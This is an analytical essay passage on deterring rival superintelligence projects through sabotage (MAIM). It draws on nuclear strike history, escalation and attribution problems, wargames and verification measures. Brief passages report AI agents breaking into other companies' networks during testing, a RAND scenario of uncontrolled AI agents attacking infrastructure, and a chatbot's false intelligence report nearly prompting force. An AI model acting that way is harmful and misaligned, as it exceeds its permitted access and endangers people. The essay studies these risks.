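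Officials had low confidence because they had little direct evidence, not because they thought a weapons program was unlikely. The reactor was not designed to supply electricity and was poorly suited to research, which left few other explanations.

Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb Syria's reactor at al-Kibar. Bush wrote in *Decision Points* (2010) that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies said it had a weapons program. The mistaken intelligence about Iraq was only a few years old. Bush proposed exposing the reactor and demanding that Syria dismantle it, with force as a last resort. Olmert feared that this would give Syria time to start the reactor, and Israel destroyed it on September 6, 2007.

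Israel and the United States had much the same evidence but made opposite decisions. In the terms of the earlier decision rule, Israel had a higher *D*, the harm from doing nothing, because a Syrian bomb would have threatened it directly. The United States also had a high *K*, the harm from acting, because it had more than 150,000 troops in neighboring Iraq. Two states that agreed completely about a rival's AI research could likewise disagree about sabotaging it because their values of *D* and *K* differed.

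Syria did not retaliate, probably partly because Israel and the United States stayed quiet about the strike. Israel did not admit the strike until 2018, so President Bashar al-Assad could claim that the planes had hit an unimportant military building. Retaliating would have drawn attention to a reactor that Syria had hidden from international inspectors. The Washington Times (2008) reported that American officials withheld their intelligence for seven months to avoid provoking Syria to retaliate.

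A state that sabotaged an AI project might likewise explain itself privately and say nothing in public. This could plausibly work after a cyberattack that looked like a fault, but it would be much harder after a missile strike on a datacenter with thousands of customers, or if the victim had been advertising the project.

As far as anyone knows, Syria never rebuilt the reactor. Al-Kibar is therefore the best example of an attack that stopped a program, although the civil war that began in 2011 would have made rebuilding very difficult anyway. Syria had depended on foreign help and put its most important equipment in one building.

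The strikes are less encouraging as evidence for deterrence. Syria started building a reactor 20 years after the Osirak strike, even though Israel had warned, in what became known as the Begin Doctrine, that it would stop its enemies from developing nuclear weapons. The warning seems to have encouraged Syria to hide the project rather than abandon it. It may have deterred some other government from ever starting, but such a decision leaves little evidence.

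### Stuxnet

The attacks on Iran began covertly. Experts widely attribute the Stuxnet computer worm to the United States and Israel. It entered the control systems at the Natanz enrichment plant and changed the speed of the centrifuges until they broke, while showing the operators normal readings.

Stuxnet is unusually useful evidence because inspectors regularly counted the centrifuges at Natanz. Iran removed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000, or 11%, in late 2009 and early 2010. American officials reportedly believed that the worm and related operations had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. Outside experts were more doubtful, because Iran produced more enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009. By late 2013, Iran had about twice as many centrifuges as before the attack.

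Security researchers discovered the Stuxnet worm in June 2010, and Iran could then clean its systems and improve its defenses. The attackers had used up several previously unknown software flaws to delay Iran's nuclear program by two years at most. But nobody died, and Iran did not start a war over it. For a state that only wanted time to negotiate, the attack might have been a reasonable choice.

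Later sabotage had a worse result. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and damaged centrifuges. Iran blamed Israel and within days began enriching uranium to 60%, its highest level yet. The sabotage left Iran with fewer working centrifuges but gave it a reason, or at least an excuse, to move closer to weapons-grade uranium. An AI developer might respond to sabotage similarly, for instance by automating research sooner to make up for lost time.

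### The strikes of June 2025

By June 2025, governments knew a great deal about Iran's nuclear capabilities. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had access to all of Iran's declared nuclear sites. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten bombs if enriched further (Murphy, 2026, *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*). American agencies thought Iran could build a weapon in three to six months.

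Israel and the United States had much less evidence that Iran intended to build a nuclear weapon than that it could. The IAEA had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons program. Davenport (2025), in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*, notes that neither attacker presented intelligence that Iran had decided to build a weapon. Israel was therefore acting on a threshold of capability, and Iran's uranium stockpile was by then well past the amount in Netanyahu's 2012 red line.

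The timing of Israel's attack seems to have depended more on opportunity than on new technical progress by Iran. Israel had weakened Iran's air defenses the previous October and badly damaged Iran's ally Hezbollah. President Trump's 60-day deadline for nuclear talks had just expired, although another round was due within days. On June 12 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on June 13, but Israel began bombing that day.

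Israel could not destroy the deeply buried plant at Fordow on its own. Davenport suggests that Netanyahu hoped to draw in the United States, which bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on June 21. Iran fired missiles at Israel throughout the war. It also attacked an American air base in Qatar but warned Washington beforehand. A ceasefire followed.

Official estimates of the damage varied widely. Davenport reports the first five estimates in the table, and Slattery, Landay and Banco of Reuters report the last.

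| Source | What it estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, June 2025 | Setback to the program | "Maybe a few months" |
| IAEA director general Rafael Grossi, June 2025 | Time until Iran could resume enrichment | Months |
| US intelligence director Tulsi Gabbard, June 2025 | Time to rebuild the three sites | Years |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission, June 2025 | Setback to Iran's ability to build weapons | "Many years" |
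| Pentagon, July 2025 | Setback to the program | One to two years |
| US intelligence agencies, summer 2025 | Time to build a bomb | 9 to 12 months, up from 3 to 6 |

Some of these estimates are compatible, since Iran might need years to rebuild Natanz but only months to enrich a small amount of uranium somewhere else. The last estimate matters most for judging whether the strikes worked, because it concerns the outcome the attackers wanted to prevent. It implies that strikes by two air forces, using the largest conventional bomb in the American arsenal, delayed that outcome by about six months.

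Those six months come from an estimate of how long Iran would take to build a bomb after deciding to do so, so the time does not start running until Iran decides. Agencies still gave the same range in May 2026, almost a year later.

### Iran after the strikes

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. According to TIME (2026), Trump told congressional leaders that Iran would have had a nuclear weapon if the United States had not struck within two weeks. But Gabbard told the Senate in written testimony that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment program and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it. At the hearing the next day, she instead said Iran had been trying to recover from the damage (Al-Monitor, *Gabbard no sign Iran was rebuilding nuclear program after June strikes*, 2026).

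Neither version supports the claim that Iran was two weeks away from a bomb. An outsider could not tell from them which threshold, if any, Iran had crossed. The president's decision to attack did not depend on the intelligence agencies finding that Iran had crossed one.

The new war did little further damage to the nuclear program. Slattery and colleagues' sources said this was partly because American forces concentrated on Iran's leadership, conventional forces and military industry. Few important nuclear targets remained that the attackers could easily and safely destroy. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, told Slattery and colleagues that Iran probably kept its nuclear material too deep underground for American bombs to reach. Officials considered sending troops to seize the material.

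Iran may be further from a bomb than the official estimate implies. Israel has killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists, and the former inspector David Albright thinks this has made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. American officials argue that Iran could no longer defend its nuclear sites if it rushed to build a bomb. These gains for the attackers are difficult to measure.

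The harm has been easier to see. Iran choked off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil, and caused a global energy crisis. A truce in April did not end the conflict. By early December 2026 the war had lasted nine months and the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports, according to Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026). Trump no longer wanted an agreement, and Iran threatened to stop other countries in the region from exporting oil if it could not export its own.

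The attackers and everyone else have also lost most of their ability to monitor the program. A law that took effect in July 2025 barred Iran from cooperating with the IAEA until it received assurances about the security of its nuclear sites and scientists. According to the IAEA (2025), inspectors had returned to many undamaged facilities by November 2025 but not to the bombed ones. Four Western governments complained in a September joint statement, the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), that inspectors had not entered any declared facility since June.

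As of November 2026, inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant in the latest quarter, and nobody outside Iran could account for the highly enriched uranium (Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Inspectors had planned to visit the new Isfahan plant on the day the bombing began. The IAEA did not know exactly where that plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

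Western governments say that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA says that blaming Iran for the disruption to inspections reverses cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran is legally required to admit inspectors, but it has an obvious reason to fear that their reports could help its enemies choose targets. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that Tehran also refuses to send its enriched uranium abroad.

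Iran still has no known nuclear weapon, and the strikes wrecked the three enrichment plants it was operating. But it probably still has most of its uranium, and almost all the enrichment needed for a weapon had already been done on it. Perry World House (2026), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, concludes that efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to negotiate away the program have not succeeded so far. If there is another warning, Israel and the United States will have worse evidence for judging it than they had in June 2025.

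### Why the United States did not attack China

Iraq, Syria and Iran were all much weaker than their attackers. American deliberations about China in the early 1960s are a closer match for AI deterrence, because China was already a major power, though it did not yet have nuclear weapons.

President John F. Kennedy considered a nuclear-armed China extremely dangerous. In July 1963 his administration told its envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's nuclear program or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested. American officials also studied air strikes and sabotage by agents from Taiwan.

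Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued against an attack on China's nuclear facilities because he thought a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks. American intelligence might not have found every important facility, and China could rebuild whatever the United States destroyed. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack the facilities without provocation.

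China carried out its first nuclear test on October 16, 1964. Weeks earlier, American analysts had judged a test unlikely before the end of the year. They had expected the first bomb to use plutonium and had been watching a suspected reactor at Baotou, but China used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou. Bombing Baotou alone could have started a war without delaying the test.

The Soviet Union considered a similar attack in 1969, after fighting with China on their border. By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union never launched one. This case is even closer to the situation MAIM describes because both sides had nuclear weapons, although China had very few.

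Defenders of MAIM could reply that the United States accepted a Chinese bomb because it could tolerate one. China could not have disarmed the United States with a few bombs, whereas the sole owner of a superintelligence might be able to. The reply is fair, but the case for sabotage then depends on leaders believing a forecast about a technology nobody has seen. Some of the worst fears Kennedy's advisers had about a nuclear China were wrong, even though they had seen what nuclear weapons could do.

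### When states attack nuclear programs

These cases may not be representative. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Matthew Fuhrmann surveys past occasions when states bombed nuclear facilities or considered doing so, and describes such attacks as relatively rare. In a statistical study published in 2010, Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps examined cases from 1941 to 2000 in which the target did not yet have nuclear weapons. They found that a state was more likely to attack a nuclear program, or consider attacking it, if it had fought the target before, if the target was highly autocratic, or if the two countries' foreign policy interests diverged.

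From the US side, all three conditions apply, because the two countries fought in Korea, China is highly autocratic, and their interests often conflict. From China's side, only the past war and the conflicting interests apply. Given these findings, it would not be surprising if either government at least considered sabotaging the other's AI program.

Launching an attack is a much larger step than considering one, as the decisions not to strike China in 1964 and 1969 show. The findings also suggest that states respond to who owns a program as well as how advanced it is. Even if an AI threshold looked neutral on paper, states would probably apply it more strictly to enemies than to friends.

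### How well the comparison fits AI

The nuclear cases support one part of MAIM fairly well. States sometimes attack a rival's technology before it becomes a weapon, even with little evidence that the rival has decided to build one. None of the three target countries was about to launch a nuclear attack, so all of these strikes were preventive by the ordinary definitions, whatever the attackers called them.

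The strikes are a less helpful guide to whether sabotage would work against a leading AI power. The attackers had one main target at Osirak and one at al-Kibar. Iran had three operating enrichment plants, all declared to inspectors, and a fourth at an unknown location was enough to leave the result in doubt. American and Chinese companies have many large datacenters and can move work between them, so outsiders might know where most of the large sites are but not which one is running the work they want to stop.

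Nuclear facilities are easier to recognize than datacenters used for recursive AI improvement. Even al-Kibar, which Syria had disguised, contained equipment that made sense only in a reactor. Such a datacenter has no equipment that distinctive. Unlike Iraq's reactor, it might also serve hospitals, banks and companies in the attacker's own country, which would lose service in an attack.

Although the comparison favors defenders in some respects, an AI developer might find it harder than Iran to continue in secret after losing its main sites. Iran's most valuable asset after the strikes was a few hundred kilograms of uranium that it could store in tunnels. The closest equivalent in AI is a set of model weights, which can be copied and is even easier to hide. But weights are of little use for a recursion without a very large number of chips, which are hard to hide or replace.

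A short delay could also matter more in AI than in a nuclear program. If two countries are only months apart, a six-month delay might let the attacker catch up or take the lead, and Hendrycks and Khoja intend MAIM only as a temporary arrangement. But if each attack delayed the rival by six months, a three-year pause would take about six attacks, and the rival would learn from each one. Israel and the United States attacked Iran twice in less than nine months and have still not secured an agreement.

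The largest difference between these strikes and an attack on a rival power's AI project is the risk of retaliation. Iraq was busy fighting Iran in 1981, and Syria chose to stay quiet. Iran had no nuclear weapons and a badly damaged military in 2026, yet it still caused a global energy crisis. The United States, China and Russia could do far more harm. None of these attackers risked a nuclear reply from the country it bombed. Hendrycks and Khoja's comparison with Iran therefore shows that a much stronger state may attack a weaker one, which is not the situation MAIM is mainly meant to stabilize.

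Iran's history also suggests that threatening an attack can achieve more than carrying it out. Under pressure from sanctions and possible military action, Iran accepted the 2015 agreement, with its one-year breakout time and extensive access for inspectors. The 2025 strikes left Iran nine to twelve months from a bomb. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the agreement provided a broadly similar margin and also let other governments check that Iran was complying.

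## How sabotage on uncertain evidence could escalate

Unlike the strikes on Iraq, Syria and Iran, sabotage between the United States and China would risk a nuclear reply. An attacker that misread its evidence would have provoked a nuclear power without cause, and even if it read the evidence correctly, the victim might not accept that the attack was justified.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, made this danger central to their critique of MAIM. They argued that each side would study the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia" because nobody could easily tell when a rival's program had reached the critical moment. The result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps raises a related worry that ambiguity in the period before anyone has AGI increases the risk of miscalculation.

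Mazarr's later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War because it relies mainly on striking first. A first strike works only while the rival's project is unfinished, since a state that had completed a superintelligence could probably block the attack. The watching state therefore has to act before the project is finished, which gives the racing state a reason to speed up.

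Leaders watching a research program would usually have weeks or months to respond, rather than the minutes they have after a missile warning, so "hair-trigger" overstates the time pressure. But the RAND critics are right that more time doesn't help much if the evidence stays ambiguous.

### A false alarm over a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the American military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and began planning to intercept the ship. The report was false, as Lillis and Cohen revealed for CNN in September (*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, 2026). An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked an AI chatbot to analyze the ship's manifest, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'*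 (2026). Officials discovered the mistake shortly before the planned operation (Mehta, *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*, 2026).

The story comes from unnamed sources and is easy to exaggerate. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, thinks the incident could have led to human extinction. Boarding a cargo ship is several steps short of that, and a similar mistake in 1993 infuriated China but ended without a shot fired. American officials believed that a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and the US Navy followed it for weeks. Inspectors searched the ship in Saudi Arabia and found no such ingredients.

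The 2026 incident is still relevant to MAIM because one bad report nearly led to the use of force against a nuclear power's ship. The claim was specific, and commanders received it in wartime, when they were probably more willing to believe it. A report that a Chinese laboratory had fully automated its research would be at least as alarming, and a physical search could not settle it as it could a claim about a ship's cargo.

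### Striking first for fear of being struck

Arnold describes a spiral in which each government prepares to strike because it thinks the other is about to. Thomas Schelling had called this problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Its severity depends on how much a state gains by going first.

Suppose a state loses 10 if its rival strikes first, 6 if it strikes first itself, and nothing if neither strikes. If *q* is the chance that the rival is about to strike, the state loses 10*q* on average by waiting, so striking first is better only when *q* is above 60%. If the state has already hidden malware in its rival's systems, and this reduces its loss from striking first to 2, the threshold falls to 20%. Preparing access in advance lets a government respond faster to a real warning, but also makes it more willing to act on mere suspicion.

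Attacking an AI project probably offers less of a first-strike advantage than attacking a nuclear arsenal. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM saw no general reason why a state whose project had been sabotaged could not sabotage the attacker's in return. Its hackers and missiles would still work. This ability to retaliate is a source of stability, but it would weaken if governments came to depend on AI for their cyberattacks, since destroying a state's chips would then disarm its hackers too.

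Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with little AI of its own, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Its rivals could not restrain it by threatening its AI program, because it would have little AI to lose.

Governments may also disagree about how urgent the situation is. In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, Predd and colleagues found that players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had to respond to an AGI, which in turn depended on how they defined it. Two governments looking at the same laboratory could disagree about whether this was their last chance to act, partly because they defined AGI differently.

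### When covert sabotage fails

Covert sabotage can leave the attacker worse off if it fails, even though it looks like the cautious option. If the victim finds the intrusion, the attacker loses its access and probably some of its intelligence, and has less time left to act. It can then give up or escalate.

Israel eventually escalated from sabotage to air strikes in both Iraq and Iran. Its agents blew up reactor parts in France two years before it bombed the Osirak reactor, and Stuxnet and later sabotage preceded the 2025 strikes on Iran. Years passed in each case, so a failed covert attack does not force a state to escalate quickly. But a state that expected an intelligence recursion within months might feel it could not wait.

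Suppose covert sabotage has a 30% chance of stopping a project and, if that fails, an overt cyberattack has a 40% chance. A state that keeps escalating until something works has a 42% chance (0.7 × 0.6) of having to decide whether to fire missiles. It may have started with evidence that justified only covert sabotage. Under the earlier decision rule, it should demand much stronger evidence before each escalation, but leaders who have already attacked may find it hard to stop and admit that the attack achieved nothing.

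A state's analysts may also misinterpret a failed sabotage attempt. If the state sabotaged the wrong datacenter, the rival's research would continue as before, and the analysts might conclude that the rival had recovered quickly and that its project was larger and more resilient than they had thought.

Sabotage could often fail to stop an AI project. In the exercises that Abecassis described in an essay for MIRI, sabotage slowed AI projects but never stopped them. These are one observer's impressions of games, so they are weak evidence of how well real sabotage would work. But if they are roughly right, a state that relied on sabotage would often have to choose between repeating it, escalating and giving up.

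### Ordinary faults and mistaken blame

Large training runs often break down even without sabotage. Meta reported in 2024 that the training of its largest Llama 3 model, on 16,384 chips, had stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Hardware problems caused most of the stoppages. A skilled saboteur would try to disguise an attack as one of these failures, and a nervous government might mistake an ordinary failure for an attack.

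Suppose a laboratory has 400 failures, four of them caused by sabotage. Investigators find something suspicious, such as an unexplained login, in 80% of the sabotaged cases and 5% of the others. They would then have about three suspicious failures caused by sabotage and 20 with other causes, so a government that retaliated for every suspicious failure would be wrong about six times in seven.

AI agents make it harder to know whom to blame. Biddle notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed incidents in which their software unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during internal testing. No government ordered those intrusions. If an American company's agents did the same to a Chinese laboratory during a crisis, Beijing would have good reason to suspect Washington and could not rule it out based on a denial alone. Wildeford and Delaney expect that advanced AI could imitate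 another country's coding style and methods, which would let an attacker frame that country.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on attribution. This is true for deterring the racing state but not for preventing escalation, because a victim that blames the wrong country may attack a government that did nothing. Missile strikes are much easier to trace, so most of this danger lies on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, which otherwise look the safest.

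Careful attribution can also be slow. The NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine in June 2017, but the American and British governments did not publicly blame the Russian military until February 2018. They may have been privately confident well before then, but a government under pressure to respond to a crippled AI project might not wait even a few weeks.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

RAND has studied how attribution affects the advice officials give. In *Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025), Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues describe an exercise they ran four times within two months. Each run lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 participants, who played senior American officials advising the president. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

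In the first turn, the players learned that a huge cyberattack on American vehicles, robots, and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that the attackers were AI agents that no one controlled.

During the first turn, the players' advice depended heavily on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response to preempt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. They recognized that the United States could hardly mobilize against China while working closely with it. They also leaned toward aggressive options because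 they didn't know whether more attacks were coming.

A team that acted on suspicion of China would therefore have confronted the country whose help it most needed. The players did identify measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating datacenters that might be compromised.

The exercises are only indirect evidence about MAIM. RAND designed the scenario to explore loss of control over AI, and the fictional attack killed civilians, whereas a disrupted training run might harm nobody. No team played China, so nobody could respond to the American moves. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs. The discussions show which questions experienced people consider important in such a crisis, but not how often a real one would end in war.

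### Damage beyond the laboratory

An attack on a shared datacenter would also interrupt its civilian customers' services, and malware can spread far beyond its target. NotPetya was a Russian attack on Ukraine, but it crippled the shipping company Maersk and the drugmaker Merck, and the White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

Strikes on a project's electricity supply could be worse. Delaney lists the energy infrastructure behind frontier training as a possible target of a maiming attack, and homes and hospitals may depend on the same grid. A government might tolerate the loss of a training run that the public never heard about, but it could not ignore patients dying in a blackout. If the datacenter had foreign customers, their governments might join the dispute.

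The victim could also retaliate against targets other than AI. If China sabotaged the leading American project, Washington might consider destroying a less advanced Chinese one poor compensation and instead impose sanctions or attack the Chinese units responsible. Iran, which could not do comparable damage to its attackers' nuclear facilities, disrupted the world's oil supply. The players in Robot Insurgency similarly connected a cyberattack on American soil with the Taiwan Strait.

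Similar connections have come up in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the AI race in which teams usually play technology companies and governments, such as those of the United States and China. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely.

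In other sessions, governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). The game's developers say they have grown more concerned about this over time. Their findings come from facilitators' observations of 43 games over four years, a fairly large number for this kind of evidence. However, in the Paris session the moderator decided how the export ban affected the odds of an invasion, so that result partly reflects what the game's designers already believed.

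### Deterring the saboteur

Wildeford and Delaney point out that the watched state can also deter attacks by threatening to retaliate for any maiming attack. They cite the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of American nuclear policy under the first Trump administration, which they interpret as a declaration that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might then prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

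The review said that the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances, which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", such as attacks on civilian infrastructure or nuclear command systems. A corrupted training run would hardly qualify, but a cyberattack that blacked out several states might. The threat is therefore most believable against the most severe attacks on the escalation ladder, and it may encourage attackers to prefer quiet sabotage that the victim could misattribute.

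Even an unlikely nuclear response could be a strong deterrent. If nuclear war would be as bad for the watching state as its rival's superintelligence, an attack makes sense only if it is more likely to succeed than to start a nuclear war. A missile strike with a 60% chance of success and a 20% chance of causing nuclear war meets this condition, but the state would also have to be at least 33% sure that its rival had crossed the threshold. A covert attack with a 10% chance of success does not make sense if the chance of nuclear war is 10% or more.

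Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States could build a strategy on this. It would commit in advance to massive retaliation, harden its AI projects and make it hard for rivals to judge how advanced they were. The strategy is risky, but they do not think it is obviously riskier than MAIM without an agreed escalation ladder and red lines. The defender of MAIM who replied to them considered the strategy plausible but destabilizing. If one state promised to sabotage any bid for dominance and the other promised massive retaliation for any sabotage, peace would depend on one of them backing down.

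*Against racing to AGI* warns that better cyber defense could leave only the threat of missiles. In the earlier example, a state had to be 10% sure before a covert cyberattack and 83% sure before a missile strike. Without the cyberattack, a state that was 50% sure would have no justified way to intervene. If new evidence then made it 83% sure, its first move would be a missile strike, and the rival would have received no milder warning.

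Strong cyber defenses would probably make attacks rarer but more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend that states avoid hardening AI development in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Governments can perhaps agree not to bury datacenters, but they can't reasonably ask companies to stay vulnerable to hackers, since criminals would exploit the same weaknesses.

### Does the danger come from the race?

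Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could cause early or mistaken attacks. But they argue that any race for superintelligence would create the same fears, so the problem isn't specific to MAIM, and that many complaints about MAIM are really complaints about the race. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman express similar fears in *The Manhattan Trap*, which uses game theory to argue that such a race would endanger international stability even more than the nuclear arms race did, as the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* recounts.

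The model in Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) gives this argument some support. Root first treats competition between the United States and China as a one-round prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Mutual cooperation yields the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. The payoffs below are illustrative, with the American one first.

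| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| **The United States sabotages** | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 6 by sabotaging and 4 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 3 by sabotaging and 0 by cooperating. The United States therefore sabotages in either case, because that gives it the higher payoff. China reasons in the same way, so both sabotage and get 3 each, although each would get 4 if both cooperated.

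Neither state in this game has announced a policy of sabotage, which supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that the danger exists without one. But the result is not encouraging for deterrence, because both states carry out the sabotage that MAIM is supposed to make unnecessary. Deterrence also can't operate in a one-round game, because neither state can respond to what the other has done.

Repeating the game can change that if each state answers any sabotage by sabotaging in every later round. With the payoffs above, neither state then gains by sabotaging first as long as the chance of another round is always at least two-thirds. In Root's model, however, repeated play worsens the instability, as do possible preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" from an AGI breakthrough. The example suggests one possible reason. If a breakthrough is likely to end the competition soon, the chance of another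 round falls below two-thirds, and the threat of future punishment no longer outweighs the immediate gain from sabotage.

Root finds that cooperation may become possible once the model includes accumulating shared risks, such as misuse and misalignment. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives less reason to expect that shared danger makes states more careful. Whether it does seems to depend on how the modeler describes the danger, and it also depends on which choices the players have. Another model from RAND covers the choice to accelerate AGI development, given the perceived benefits of being first and the perceived risks, but not the choice to sabotage.

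### What a declared policy would add

The race may be dangerous without MAIM, but a declared policy of sabotage could make it more dangerous. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, proponents of MAIM call for the United States to declare the threat openly. A declaration would affect some routes to war much more than others.

| Route | Danger without a declared policy | What a declaration would add |
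|---|---|---|
| Striking first out of fear | Likely in any close race | A stated reason to expect an attack |
| Climbing after covert sabotage fails | Possible wherever states use sabotage | Pressure to continue, because stopping looks like a broken threat |
| Mistaking a fault for sabotage | Possible, though sabotage may not be the first suspicion | More suspicion after every serious fault |
| Harming civilian services | Present wherever AI projects share datacenters or power | Probably little, and a declaration could exclude such targets |
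| Retaliating against non-AI targets | Possible after any serious attack | More risk if the declaration itself threatens such targets |

A rival's declaration could make investigators much more suspicious. In the example of 400 failures, investigators who expected 1% to be sabotage would put the probability of sabotage at 14% after finding a suspicious sign. If the declaration led them to expect 5%, the same sign would raise the probability to 46%. They might then recommend retaliation for a fault they would otherwise have dismissed, even if the rival had never attacked anything.

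Hendrycks and Khoja believe that an escalation ladder would reduce the danger by letting states show growing concern before resorting to force. This is plausible if rivals respond to the early steps. In the earlier example, a state that kept escalating had a 42% chance of having to decide whether to use missiles. If its rival had an even chance of backing down after each failed attack, the figure would fall to about 10%. If the rival never backed down, the ladder would delay the decision without making it less likely.

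The escalation ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues propose ranks only the attacker's options, but escalation depends just as much on how the victim responds. A government might answer covert sabotage with an overt attack because it misjudged who was responsible, or because the sabotage did more damage than the attacker intended. To be useful in a crisis, an agreed ladder would also have to cover reasonable responses, including how long a victim should investigate before retaliating.

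Governments would also need a way to ask each other about suspicious failures. Players in all four Robot Insurgency exercises wanted a back channel to China for dealing with a rogue AI, and the channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 could serve a similar purpose. A government that wasn't involved in a failure could offer evidence or help investigate. But a guilty government would also deny involvement, so asking might be more useful for gaining time than for finding out what happened.

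## Inspection and transparency measures to verify thresholds

A government's denial that it has automated its AI research is more credible if its rival can verify it. Spies can do some of this verification without permission, but the measures discussed here need the cooperation of the state being watched. That state might let its rival count its chips or measure how it uses them.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assesses how well states could verify several kinds of AI agreement. It concludes that states cannot yet verify rules on what datacenters compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. The forecast assumes unfavorable technical conditions, with algorithms improving quickly and developers able to train models across many small sites, but it depends on governments wanting verification enough to build the equipment.

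Six measures could contribute.

| Measure | Threshold it could verify | What else it might reveal | How a state could cheat | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registration and location checks | Chip production, concentration of compute | Military sites and targets for an attack | Smuggle chips, or leave old ones off the register | Export licenses exist, but no international register |
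| Accounting for chip use | Large training run | How busy each datacenter is | Disguise forbidden work as permitted work | Experimental |
| On-chip records of training | Large training run | Model details, if the protection fails | Tamper with the chip or its software | A design that relies partly on existing security features |
| Site visits and interviews | Any, to some degree | Whatever inspectors see and hear | Move equipment, coach staff | Routine for nuclear material, but not for AI |
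| Machine inspection that reports only a verdict | Large training run, dangerous capability, perhaps a recursion | Little, if the machine is secure | Supply false data, break into the machine | Small demonstrations |
| Joint off-switches | None, but they could enforce any of them | Which chips a state depends on | Disable the switch, use unregistered chips | Proposals only |

### Registering chips and checking where they are

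A chip register would record each chip's serial number at the factory and every later sale or move. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such a register. New chips would be fairly easy to track at the source, since only three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory they need. When they join, countries would have to declare the chips they already own.

To check a chip's location, a server can send it a question that only that chip can answer and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the server. That could show that a chip sold to Texas is not in Beijing, but not which building it is in. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply,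 but not closer. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could answer from anywhere.

Harack and colleagues warn that armed forces will not want a rival to know where all their chips are. They suggest research into datacenters in shipping containers, which inspectors could monitor electronically while the owner moved them to secret locations. This would protect the monitored state, but it would undermine MAIM, because a rival can't easily sabotage a datacenter it can't find.

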